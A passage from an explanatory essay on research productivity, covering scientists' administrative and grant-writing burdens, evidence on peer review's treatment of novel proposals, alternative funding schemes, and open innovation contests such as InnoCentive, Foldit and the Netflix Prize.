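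Administration's share of time may not have stayed flat even from 2005 to 2012. According to Rockwell, the 2005 survey excluded the writing of new applications and competitive renewals, which the 2012 survey counted. Without proposals, administration in 2012 would have taken about 32% of the remaining time, a fall from 2005. However, respondents in 2005 may have counted their proposals anyway, since the question mentioned preparing budgets. They reported spending 22.6% of their time on all the work before an award, close to the 21.1% that proposals and approvals together took in 2012.

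Schneider and colleagues also found that research as a whole had fallen from 58% to 50% of working time since 2005, while service unrelated to research had grown from 14% to 20%. They warn that changes in question wording may account for some of these shifts.

The clearest evidence of a real fall in research time comes from agricultural science. In *Making time for science*, Barham, Foltz and Prager (2014) studied agricultural and life scientists at leading American research universities from 1975 to 2005. The scientists' research time fell by about 20% and their administrative time doubled. Teaching time changed little, and most of the lost research time went to winning and managing grants and to other administrative work.

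A companion study, *Making Time for Agricultural and Life Science Research* (Prager, Foltz and Barham, 2015), found that these scientists became more productive per hour of research after 1980, especially outside the top ten universities. UW-Madison's *Less time for science* (2014) quotes its conclusion that the benefits had been substantially "swallowed by increases in administrative work and the search for competitive grants". The study measured output in journal articles, so it does not show that an hour of research brought more progress in farming, but it does suggest that the hours lost to administration substantially reduced research output.

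Regulation is often blamed for taking scientists' time away from research, and it has grown. Masucci cites a count by the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research institutions, in which new or substantially modified rules for federally funded research increased by 172% between 2013 and 2023. Since 2023, for example, the NIH has required a plan for managing and sharing data from every project it funds. Previously, only projects costing $500,000 a year or more needed one.

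But the time scientists spend on administration has not grown as fast as regulation. Administration's share of project time rose by only two percentage points between 2012 and 2018, and much of this work has little to do with regulation. In the 2012 survey, the 6% of project leaders who faced few systematic requirements still spent 31% of their project time on administration, because they too had to write proposals and reports. Those with the heaviest requirements, often for research on animals or human subjects, spent 46%.

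### What a funded proposal costs

Proposals are the largest single item in the 2012 survey, and most of them fail. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists about their latest application to an American federal agency. It recruited them through professional societies and appeals to colleagues, so the response rate is unknown. The average proposal took the lead scientist 116 hours and collaborators 55 hours, for a total of 171. Scientists who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win funding.

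People may misremember how many hours they spent, but one researcher logged the time and found that each proposal took 80 to 100 hours (*If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It*). Reusing a rejected proposal saved hardly any time.

The number of hours spent per successful proposal is the hours per proposal divided by the success rate. The table uses von Hippel and von Hippel's figure of 171 hours per proposal.

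| Success rate | Hours per funded proposal | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 342 | 9 |
| 30% | 570 | 14 |
| 20% | 855 | 21 |
| 10% | 1,710 | 43 |

Success rates at the NIH and the National Science Foundation were around 20% when von Hippel and von Hippel did their survey. Scientists without a recent grant face worse odds. Among respondents who knew the result of a new application, 17 of the 35 who had won funding in the previous three years won again, compared with one of the 15 who had not. The samples are tiny, but the von Hippels estimate that unfunded scientists and newcomers effectively face a success rate of about 12%, or more than 1,400 hours for each successful proposal.

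Studies in other countries give costs of the same order:

- In Australia, Herbert and colleagues surveyed people who had applied to the National Health and Medical Research Council in March 2012. *A survey of early-career researchers in Australia* summarises the result: an average proposal took 34 days and 21% succeeded. All the applications together consumed 550 working years, 435 of them on proposals that failed.
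- In Austria, Schweiger (2023), in *Can't We Do Better?*, found that a new proposal for energy research took about 50 working days, which came to about 300 days for each one funded.
- In Britain, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed applicants to two research councils between 2022 and 2023. The median lead applicant spent 25 days on a proposal, though only 9% of those invited to answer the main applicant survey did so.

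Pollitt and colleagues also converted the time into money. They estimated that an application cost £24,445 on average, including the time of reviewers and panel members, or about 3% of the average request of £849,030. With a success rate of 23%, the applications behind each award together cost 13% of its value. Applicants bore 89% of the cost. A 2006 study by the British research councils also estimated 13%. The two studies used different methods, but comparing them gives no sign that applying has become more expensive relative to the money on offer.

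The cost of applying puts cheap projects at a particular disadvantage. At $68 an hour, the 171 hours spent on an application are worth about $11,600. A scientist who wants $20,000 for a small experiment and has a 20% chance of getting it can expect $4,000 on average, which is less than the cost of applying, however good the idea. Some inexpensive research may therefore go undone unless a university has small sums to give away. This is more direct support than anything in the workload surveys for the view that cheap opportunities are being missed.

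Shorter forms would save applicants time only if success rates held up. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes an Australian health research scheme whose applicants spent about seven days each in 2012 and 2013. In its second round, 89 eligible applicants competed for five grants with a median budget of about AU$75,000. At 7.2 days each, that is 128 days of applicants' time per grant. The lead applicants in Britain spent about 109 days per funded grant, based on a median of 25 days per application and a success rate of 23%, and their grants were many times larger.

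### Work that someone has to do

Some of this time still contributes to research. Pollitt and colleagues asked applicants how they had divided their time. Writing the scientific case took 30% of it, background reading and preliminary analysis 14%, and designing the research another 14%. A scientist would need to do much of that before starting any serious project. Budgets took 9%, and documents such as data management plans another 9%. Eighty per cent of applicants said that applying had improved their thinking at least somewhat, although 86% rated the burden of the main application as high or very high. The benefit is probably smaller for a third or fourth proposal on the same idea.

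Some of the administration after an award is essential to a laboratory, such as hiring staff, ordering equipment and checking that a trial is safe. Rockwell grants that some of these tasks are intrinsic to research and that others protect its integrity. She objects mainly to duplicated requirements and the lack of help. In 2005, 97% of respondents said that trained administrators could effectively do some of the grant management that respondents were doing themselves.

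In 2012 the median project leader surveyed estimated that adequate help would save about 27% of the time spent on administration. That would cut administration from 42% to about 31% of project time and raise time spent on active research by a fifth. But about a quarter of respondents expected to save a tenth of their administrative time or less, while a fifth expected to save more than half. Research per dollar would rise by less than research per scientist, because the helpers would also have to be paid.

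### How much of the decline lost time could explain

Bloom and colleagues count all research spending as effort, so time that a salaried scientist spends on forms lowers measured research productivity. The effect would be largest if scientists once spent all their project time on active research and now spend 55.7% of it that way. Each salary would then buy 55.7% as much research as before, a 1.8-fold fall (1 ÷ 0.557). If λ is 1, research productivity would also fall 1.8-fold, compared with the 18-fold fall in chips and the 41-fold fall in the economy as a whole. If λ is 0.75, it would fall about 1.5-fold.

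A harsher assumption doesn't change the conclusion much. If scientists had once spent the entire working week on research and now spent only about a third of it, as the 2012 figures imply, their research time would have fallen about threefold. This exaggerates the loss, because it counts time spent on teaching and clinical work as lost research time.

The 1.8-fold limit is far too high for most of the research that Bloom and colleagues studied. Companies carry out most American research and development, and few of their engineers write federal grant proposals, so the chip figures, which come from company budgets, would hardly change. Even in universities, the surveys cover project leaders, while students and junior researchers do much of the laboratory work and probably less of the administration.

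For university science, the 20% drop that Barham and colleagues measured is a better guide, because it is a change over time. It would lower research productivity 1.25-fold over thirty years, or about 0.7% a year, while research productivity in the economy fell about 5% a year. Measured research productivity also fell far faster than 0.7% a year in corn, a crop that public agricultural scientists work on directly.

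The critics' other adjustments reduce the economy-wide decline in research productivity to about fourfold, and lost time looks more important against that smaller decline. Dividing by the full 1.8-fold effect of lost time would leave a decline of a little over twofold. But that calculation adds one generous assumption to several others, and it treats all company researchers as having as much paperwork as professors.

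Abolishing administration altogether would not change the trend either. It would raise active research on federal projects once, by about 80%, which would make up for about 11 years of decline.

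## Do funders and reviewers turn away good unusual ideas?

The weeks scientists spend on each funded proposal would be easier to justify if the competition reliably picked the best projects. Most public funders use peer review, in which other scientists score each proposal, and fund the highest-scoring proposals until the money runs out. Scientists have long complained that this favours safe work. If they are right, valuable but unusual projects may be going unfunded, which would fit the neglect picture.

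Funders and reviewers turn away good unusual ideas if panels mark unusual proposals down and those proposals would have led to better research than the safer ones funded instead. Economists have found a fair amount of evidence that panels mark unusual proposals down, but know much less about whether funding them would have led to better research.

### How a panel can end up playing safe

Agencies typically rank proposals by their average score. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader point out in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that this puts novel ideas at a disadvantage, because they are less likely to get high marks from every reviewer. Suppose three reviewers score proposals from 1 to 9, and only those that average at least 7 are funded. A predictable project that gets 7, 7 and 7 succeeds, while an unusual one that gets 9, 9 and 2 averages 6.7 and fails, although two reviewers thought it outstanding.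 Both would succeed if there were enough money to fund everything above 5, but American scientists face success rates of around 20%, so one very low score can be enough to reject a proposal.

The scoring scale may also hide the value of a long shot. A project with a 10% chance of a result worth a hundred ordinary projects, and a 90% chance of nothing, is worth ten ordinary projects on average. But a reviewer who expects it to fail may give it a 4, and even an enthusiast can't give it more than a 9.

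Reviewers may also want to protect a theory they helped to build or keep money from a rival, but they may want their own specialism to get more attention too. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a study by the economist Danielle Li in which both favouritism and knowledge seem to affect the decisions of NIH committees. Committees were more likely to fund proposals that cited their members' work, but their decisions on those proposals also matched a citation-based measure of quality more closely than their other decisions did.

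### Two kinds of experiment on reviewers

Boudreau and colleagues tested reviewers' judgement in a real competition. An American medical school had invited ideas for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150 short proposals. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers, some of whom had never published on these diseases, and gave each one 15 randomly chosen proposals. Reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

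A librarian labelled each proposal with the standard subject terms that medical databases use, and the team measured novelty as the share of possible pairs of those terms that had never appeared together in PubMed. Scores rose slightly with novelty among the more conventional proposals but fell among the most novel fifth. After adjusting for the author's record and features of the text, a straight line fitted through all the scores put the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel, a gap about as large as the standard deviation of the scores (2.6).

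Boudreau and colleagues think that experts mark down novel proposals because they misjudge ideas that don't fit what they already know. Self-interest is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers who worked closest to a proposal's topic were no harsher than others towards novelty, even though a new approach to their own topic would threaten them most. They were harsher in general, scoring proposals about a point lower than the most distant reviewers did.

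Reviewers also disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones. In this competition, novel proposals fared worse because reviewers as a group rated them lower, not because their scores were averaged.

The experiment randomised who reviewed each proposal, but not how novel the proposals were. A pair of terms that nobody has combined before may reflect an original idea or a confused one, and Boudreau and colleagues concede that novel proposals may really have had worse prospects on average. The estimate for novelty also uses only the 689 of 2,130 scores given to proposals from within the university, because the team lacked details about the other authors.

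Discussion among reviewers may make panels more cautious. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues ran experiments in two grant competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw a made-up range of scores, presented as coming from other experts, and could then change their own. Reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.73 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.46.

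In the example above, changes of that size would lower the unusual proposal's two 9s to about 8.3 and raise its 2 to only about 2.5. Its average would drop from 6.7 to 6.3.

Some of this asymmetry arose because reviewers who began with a very high score could only see lower ones, and had more room to lower their score than to raise it. The gap narrowed among reviewers whose first score was in the middle of the scale. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores lowered theirs by 0.66 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.50. Reviewers' comments suggest why a gap remained. Those who saw lower scores tended to go back and look for faults, whereas those who saw similar or higher scores were more likely to write that they were confident in their first judgement.

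Lane and colleagues call a choice conservative when it favors a proposal with few weaknesses over one with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses. They did not measure novelty. Unusual proposals probably give reviewers more to criticize, but so do bad ones, and a reviewer who looks again may find a real flaw.

### NIH money and new ideas

In *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science* (2020), Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya looked for conservatism in published research. They dated the ideas in biomedical papers by the year each technical term first appeared in the literature, then checked which papers by American scientists acknowledged NIH money.

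The NIH had supported over 60% of contributions published between 2010 and 2016 whose newest idea was 10 to 25 years old. The share was only about 50% both for contributions with a very recent idea and for those with only long-established ideas. (A paper that dealt with several kinds of idea counted as several contributions.) Much of the NIH's support for fairly new ideas came from its spending on fast-moving areas such as genomics. When Packalen and Bhattacharya compared papers on the same kind of idea in the same research area, the funding rate for work on the newest ideas was well below average.

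Some lag is unavoidable. A scientist has to read about an idea, write a proposal, wait for the decision, do the work and publish it, which can easily take five years. Even a panel that favored new ideas would therefore have funded few papers on ideas three years old. But the delay can't easily explain why the newest ideas had no such disadvantage in the 1990s, unless the process had slowed down since then.

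This change over time makes the study more relevant to falling research productivity than the experiments are, since a constant bias would not produce a decline. But the panels may not have caused the change. Packalen and Bhattacharya had no data on rejected applications, so they could not rule out that scientists had stopped proposing such work. The NIH had been trying to encourage it. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, the agency launched an award in 2007 for researchers with high-risk ideas because of long-standing concern that its reviewers were biased against unconventional research.

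### Novel papers do well, but late

If reviewers undervalue unusual work, the unusual work that does get done should turn out better than they expect. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) followed more than a million papers from 2001 over 14 years. They called a paper novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. Only 11% of papers were novel, and they called the top 1% in each field "highly novel".

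Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited in their field. They were also riskier, with citations that varied 15% more than those of comparable papers. In the first three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they became more likely only from the fourth year. They appeared in journals with 18% lower impact factors (a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited), and their extra success came more from citations in other fields than in their own.

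The delay in citations gives scientists a reason to choose safer projects even if panels have no prejudice against new ideas. A researcher who applies for a grant three years after publishing something very unusual will tend to have fewer citations than a colleague who did more conventional work. A panel that judges applicants by their recent record in their own field will then choose the colleague.

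A 40% increase in the odds of a hit is small in absolute terms. If about 1 in 100 ordinary papers becomes a hit of this kind, then about 1.4 in 100 highly novel papers do. Among 10,000 papers, replacing 100 ordinary ones with 100 highly novel ones would add less than half a hit to a total of about 100. Funders would gain a lot from this change only if a few novel papers were far more valuable than a typical hit. That is possible, since highly novel papers were also more likely to be cited by later hits, but counting hits can't show whether it is true.

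Selection may also explain part of the advantage. If unusual work is harder to fund and publish, the unusual papers that get published will be better than the average unusual proposal.

### When a leading scientist dies

Unusual ideas sometimes face resistance before a review panel considers them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. They used an algorithm that groups papers by content to identify the small subfields in which each scientist had recently worked, then compared these with similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died.

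After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and other scientists published more. In an earlier version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the increase at 8.6%. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier work, and wrote a disproportionate share of the highly cited papers.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants and journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, and they moved in most where the star had been especially accomplished. This kind of influence mattered more after the star's death, when newcomers were slower to enter if the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

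These results support the view that good opportunities are being missed more than most of the evidence on panels does. The newcomers presumably had some of their ideas before the death, and some of those would have been worth pursuing earlier. But a more open-minded panel would not have helped much if nobody had sent it a proposal. The gain was also smaller than the newcomers' output, because collaborators were publishing less and some newcomers would otherwise have done good work elsewhere.

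### Do better scores lead to better research?

The main evidence in favour of panels comes from Danielle Li and Leila Agha, who in 2015 compared the scores of about 130,000 funded NIH grants with what the grants produced. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a score one standard deviation worse than the average for funded grants was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. Reviewers evidently had some ability to predict which projects would succeed.

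Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20%. Given one productive and one unproductive grant from this group, the scores would have identified the productive one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Apart from the best 2%, there was almost no relationship between score and results. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* gives a similar impression from 227 funded applications. Those with better scores earned more citations on average, but applications with nearly identical scores had very different results.

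The two analyses of NIH grants are compatible. Panels may be able to recognise the very best proposals and the clearly weaker ones but not to rank those in between. The NIH and other agencies usually set the funding cutoff somewhere between the top 10% and the top 20%, where scores are least informative. If proposals just below the cutoff are about as good as those just above it, funders are turning away a lot of good work. But most of it would be ordinary good work, and funding it would take more money, because swapping it for the projects just above the cutoff would gain nothing.

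Mark Lindner and Richard Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs its peer review, explained in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) why data on funded grants can't show how well panels choose. Nearly all funded grants have good scores, so there is little variation to study. In the same way, height would look unimportant to basketball if one studied only professional players. The few applications funded despite worse scores are not typical of applications with those scores, because officials had some reason to choose them. Officials also negotiate with applicants to fix problems that reviewers raised, so the funded project differs somewhat from the one the panel scored.

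Citations are an imperfect test of a review panel's judgement. If novel work takes years to be recognised and is cited most in other fields, counting only the first few years of citations will make a panel that favours conventional projects look more accurate than it is.

### What the rejected proposals would have produced

None of these studies observed what rejected proposals would have achieved with the money. Following the rejected applicants would not be enough to find out. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that scientists abandon between a third and a half of their rejected projects, which leaves no results to count. Scientists who continue use other money and often change the plan.

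Even the success of novel papers is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. A panel biased against novelty would demand more of novel proposals, so the weakest novel projects it funded would outperform the weakest conventional ones. But novel projects could also do better on average under a fair panel, if a few were spectacular and the rest were poor. Detecting bias therefore requires comparing projects that only just won funding, but the papers Wang and colleagues studied include work of every quality, with or without a grant.

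Panels could also be biased without much harm to science. If reviewers score a novel idea one point out of ten too low, but most such ideas fail, science loses little on average. A fair panel could still turn down ideas that later prove very valuable, but those ideas were neglected only if their expected value was high at the time.

### Funding people, deciding fast and drawing lots

One alternative is to fund scientists instead of projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, funds selected biologists for several years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH grants are usually shorter and pay for a project that the scientist has described in advance. In 2011 Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had similarly strong early records. The Hughes investigators published about 40% more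 papers than would otherwise have been expected, and nearly twice as many among the top 1% by citations. They also published more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

The comparison depends on how well the NIH group was matched. Hughes picks people it expects to do exceptional work, and it may see promise that their publication records do not show. Its investigators also get more money and prestige, so freedom may explain only part of the difference. And because Hughes funds a small elite, the same terms might do less for an average scientist.

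Tyler Cowen, who wrote *The Great Stagnation*, and the businessman Patrick Collison helped set up Fast Grants in 2020 to fund Covid-19 research quickly. The application took about half an hour, and the organisers aimed to reply within 48 hours. When they later surveyed recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant. Asked about their research in general, 78% said they would change it "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked.

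Recipients have good reason to praise their funder, and the pandemic created urgent questions that ordinary grants were too slow to cover. The 78% figure is more interesting because it concerns money the scientists already had. It suggests that many of them do not work on what they think is most worthwhile, though the projects they would have chosen might not have turned out better.

Some funders use partial lotteries, in which reviewers remove unsuitable proposals and a random draw decides among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for potentially transformative ideas. In a survey of its applicants, 63% of the 126 who replied found the lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% did not, but only 40% supported it for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications.

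A lottery among the proposals that pass a first screening could help show what difference a grant makes, which studies of funded grants leave open. Because chance picks the winners, any later difference between them and the losers should come from the money. With enough applicants, a funder could also check whether the money made more difference to unusual projects than to conventional ones. But reviewers still do the screening, so a funder would learn nothing from the lottery about ideas that reviewers had screened out as too strange.

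## What do outsiders and open contests find that experts missed?

Whether funders use panels or lotteries, reviewers first decide which plans deserve consideration. Contest judges see only finished answers, so they can't reject an idea for sounding strange. An organisation publishes a problem it couldn't solve, says what would count as a solution and offers a prize to anyone who finds one. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, call this broadcast search.

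Their historical example is the British Parliament's 1714 offer of up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, insisted that only astronomy could solve the problem. John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker, solved it with an accurate clock. But a famous success doesn't show how often contests fail, so records that include failures are more useful.

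### Problems from company laboratories

InnoCentive, a website that the drug company Eli Lilly spun out in 2001, runs contests for companies with unsolved research problems. Its staff help a company's scientists describe the problem in two or three pages, and the company picks any winners without knowing who they are. Jeppesen and Lakhani analysed 166 problems that 26 companies had posted to a community of up to 80,000 people. In most cases the company's own scientists had already tried and failed, sometimes over several years.

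On average, 240 people read the full statement of a problem and ten submitted a solution. Companies awarded prizes for 49 of the 166 problems, or 29.5%. The average prize offered was about $30,000, and winning entries arrived an average of 84 days after the problem was posted.

It is hard to say whether 30% is a good result, because nobody knows how many of the problems the companies would have solved with a few more months' work. The companies may also have kept their most important problems to themselves.

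Some of the solutions came from unexpected people. Toxicologists inside and outside one company could not explain an abnormality in a drug research programme. A protein crystallographer, who would not normally see such a problem, solved it with methods common in her own field. Another company wanted a food-grade polymer that could deliver an ingredient. It gave prizes to an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist, who each solved the problem in a different way.

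Much of the knowledge behind the winning solutions existed before the contests. Among winners who answered a survey, 72.5% said their solution drew partly or wholly on earlier work, their own or someone else's. Similarly, when papers were recognised late, it was often by scientists in a different discipline from the one that had published them.

### Does distance from the field help?

Jeppesen and Lakhani also asked people who had submitted solutions how far the problem was from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). They received 320 complete answers, including 39 from winners. After adjusting for hours spent, familiarity with similar problems and other differences, they found that each additional point on the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%.

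Their explanation is that people trained in a field share assumptions about which approaches are worth trying, while an outsider may try something that is routine in another field. The company's specialists had also usually failed with their own methods before posting the problem. Problems those methods could solve never reached the site, so InnoCentive's records probably make outsiders look better, relative to insiders, than they generally are.

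Even within InnoCentive, the evidence that outsiders have an advantage is weak. The unadjusted correlation between winning and a problem's distance from the entrant's field was only 0.09. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, the adjusted result was no longer statistically significant. Respondents judged the distance themselves, presumably after learning whether they had won. Their average answer was 2.9, which puts the typical entrant between the middle of their field and its edge. People who felt completely lost would not have entered, and Jeppesen and Lakhani expect distance to stop helping beyond some point.

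Women were also more likely than men to win, after similar adjustments. Jeppesen and Lakhani had expected this because women are often excluded from the scientific establishment and may therefore see problems differently. But only seven of the 39 winners were women, and women may have entered only when confident of their solutions.

### Faster software for immune genes

The immune system makes an enormous variety of antibodies by joining short gene segments in different combinations. A researcher who reads an antibody gene has to work out which three segments the cell joined, even though the cell also added, removed and changed DNA letters. One sequencing run typically produces about 100,000 of these genes, so the software that identifies the segments has to be fast.

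*Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues, 2013) describes a contest that put this task to programmers on TopCoder, a commercial website for software contests. The contest ran for two weeks and offered $6,000 in prizes. Of the 733 people who took part, 122 submitted code, sending in 654 versions in total. None of them worked as a computational biologist.

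The organisers compared each contestant's final program with idAb, which one of them had developed for the task, and with MegaBLAST, a general-purpose program from the NIH. On 100,000 simulated genes, idAb chose the right segments 77% of the time and MegaBLAST 72%. Sixteen contestants beat idAb, and eight reached 80%. Some genes have lost the information that would identify their segments, so 80% is close to the highest possible score.

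Speed improved far more than accuracy. For a million genes, MegaBLAST took more than four hours and idAb about 47 minutes, while the three fastest entries took 16 seconds. The organisers tested the programs on simulated genes, so their accuracy on real data may differ. idAb was also one team's in-house program, perhaps written without much attention to speed. Even so, 30 entries were more accurate than software that many biologists used, which suggests that a skilled programmer could have improved on it at any time.

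Lakhani and colleagues disclose that one of them worked for TopCoder and another was a paid consultant to it during the contest, so both had an interest in the result.

### Gamers and a monkey virus

The best-known success by outsiders came from Foldit, an online game in which players twist a protein on the screen and earn points for making its shape more chemically plausible. David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, described the game's origin in the interview *Protein designer David Baker*. Volunteers who lent his laboratory their computers for protein calculations wrote to say that they could fold the proteins better than the computers did.

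In December 2010 the game's organisers posted a protein from the Mason-Pfizer monkey virus, which causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. The protein is a protease, an enzyme that cuts other proteins into working parts. Crystallographers had X-ray measurements from a crystal of the protein, but these do not give its shape directly. To work out a shape, crystallographers usually need an approximate model, often based on a related protein, which they then correct against the measurements.

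*High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues, 2011) reports that every available program failed when given the known structures of related proteases. A rough model of the same protein, made by another technique in 2003, also failed. All of these models had the wrong shape for the flap that covers the enzyme's active site.

According to Foldit's *Unsolved monkey virus protein* (2010), players received ten versions of the 2003 model and had three weeks to improve them. They produced more than a million new versions. One was close enough for Baker's software to fit it to the X-ray measurements, and crystallographers could then work out the whole structure. *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game* (Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues, 2011) lists two teams of players among its authors.

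ChemistryViews reported that the players needed only ten days, and The Scientist's *Public Solves Protein Structure* said that the problem had stumped scientists for more than ten years. Comparing the two overstates the game's contribution, because during those years scientists had made the rough model, the crystals and the software, and the players supplied one missing step.

The game's score also did not identify the best answer. The Contenders, the team credited with the solution, ranked only third on the puzzle's scoreboard. The organisers could pick out the successful model because they used X-ray measurements as a stricter test.

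Foldit players have since done well on other structures. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a competition in which a team of players built a more accurate structure than trained crystallographers, students or automatic programs. In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025) gave players 58 published structures of poor quality. Using the players' models as a starting point improved the overall quality score in 43 cases. But the fit to the X-ray measurements changed significantly in only eight cases, improving in four and worsening in four. Players had mostly made the models more physically plausible, which the game rewards heavily. Some of the best entries came entirely from automated tools and scripts, so software may be able to do part of what skilled players do.

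### Many attempts and a cheap test

A contest's sponsor needs only one good answer, and bad ones do little harm if they are easy to recognise. If each entry has an independent 5% chance of success, ten entries give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, and twenty give 64%. On InnoCentive, 75 of about 1,640 submissions won, which is just under 5%. Solved problems attracted 17 submissions on average and unsolved problems attracted 7, though easier problems would attract more entries anyway.

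The calculation works only if entrants try different things. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007) found that the number of submissions had no clear effect on whether a problem was solved, after accounting for the variety of the solvers' scientific interests. A one-standard-deviation increase in that variety raised the chance of a solution by 39%.

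Three computer scientists read the code submitted to the immune-gene contest and found ten basic techniques in 89 combinations. Entries that combined more techniques tended to score higher. idAb used three of the ten, and MegaBLAST used four.

An automatic system scored contestants' code while they worked, so nobody had to read every program to find the best one. Contestants submitted more than five versions each on average. Most research questions have no such test. A program that sorts genes can be tested in seconds, but testing a proposed cause of a disease may take years of experiments.

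### What contests cost and where they fail

InnoCentive's solvers left 117 of the 166 problems unsolved. Many problems required laboratory results, such as a working compound, while others needed only a written theory. People who read a problem were less likely to enter if it required laboratory results, so the contests worked less well for research that depends on equipment and materials.

Contests also use a great deal of unpaid labour. In Jeppesen and Lakhani's survey, winners reported spending an average of 112 hours on their solutions and losers 33. If the other entrants worked about as long, all the submissions together took roughly 61,000 hours, or 1,240 for each solved problem. An earlier study estimated that each funded American grant takes 855 hours of proposal writing when one in five succeeds, although that work only secures funding to start the research. In the immune-gene contest,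 $6,000 in prizes paid for 2,684 hours of work, or about $2.20 an hour. Some contestants enjoy the challenge or are learning, but hiring them all at $50 an hour would have cost about $134,000.

The prize money also doesn't include the work of setting the problem. For the immune-gene contest, the organisers removed all the biology and asked programmers to find which three pieces of text had gone into each longer string. They built separate datasets for practice, scoring during the contest and choosing the winners, because contestants exploit any accidental pattern they find. They also had to decide how to weigh accuracy against speed. This work required people who understood the biology well enough to know what they could leave out.

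Even a well-defined problem may matter less by the time someone solves it. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million for software that would predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. Contestants improved accuracy by more than 8.5% in the first 18 months, according to Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*. A team won the prize in 2009 by blending hundreds of models.

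Netflix never used the winning entry. The company explained that the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering work (FlowingData, 2012). Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* adds that the business had changed, since customers were now streaming films and star ratings mattered less. The contest still had some value, since Netflix adopted two algorithms that contestants had developed earlier in the contest. IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* quotes the chief technology officer of an internet radio company, who said the company had used ideas from the contest.

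### Which missed opportunities contests can find

Judging InnoCentive by its winners' time has the same hindsight problem as the chemist's 10,000 compounds, because nobody knew beforehand who would win. At $50 an hour, a winner's 112 hours cost $5,600, which seems little for a problem that had occupied a company's laboratory for years, while all the entrants' time for each solved problem came to 1,240 hours, worth about $62,000, or roughly twice the average prize. The solutions could still have been cheap, since a company will usually offer far less than it expects an answer to be worth, but the records don't show what the companies gained.

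The immune-gene contest is better evidence of neglect. Biologists needed faster software and programmers already knew the techniques, but nobody had connected the two groups. The $134,000 covers everyone's time, including the losers', and every laboratory that sequences antibody genes can use the published code. AI systems trained on the literature of many fields may also find such connections, which is one reason to expect useful results from them.

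In all these contests, though, somebody already wanted the answer and could easily recognise it. These conditions exclude most neglected opportunities. Nobody could have written an InnoCentive problem about C1orf106, a neglected bowel-disease gene, that named its role in holding the gut lining together, because that role had yet to be discovered. A sponsor could have offered a prize for finding out what the gene did, but checking the entries would have required much of the laboratory work that nobody had been willing to do.

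## If cheap opportunities exist, why has nobody taken them?

An economist would doubt that many opportunities like the immune-gene software are being missed. Thousands of able people look for discoveries because a discovery brings money, a better job or a reputation, so a cheap and valuable one should not stay available for long. If one seems to have stayed available, somebody probably tried it and failed, or it costs more than it appears to.

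This is the efficient-market objection, which comes from finance. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017), on Slate Star Codex, compares a missed opportunity to a $20 bill left on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week. If the bill were real, someone would have picked it up. By the same reasoning, American cities must already have the best public transport that passengers will pay for, or an entrepreneur would have got rich by building something better.

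The more people who could have tried an idea, the more doubt the lack of a published success should cast on it. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of working, anyone who made it work would have published, and failures leave no record. If 200 people could have tried it and each had a 1% chance of trying it, there is an 87% chance that at least one did. The lack of a published success then lowers the chance that the idea works from 10% to about 1.5%. If only five people could have tried it, the chance falls only to 9.6%.

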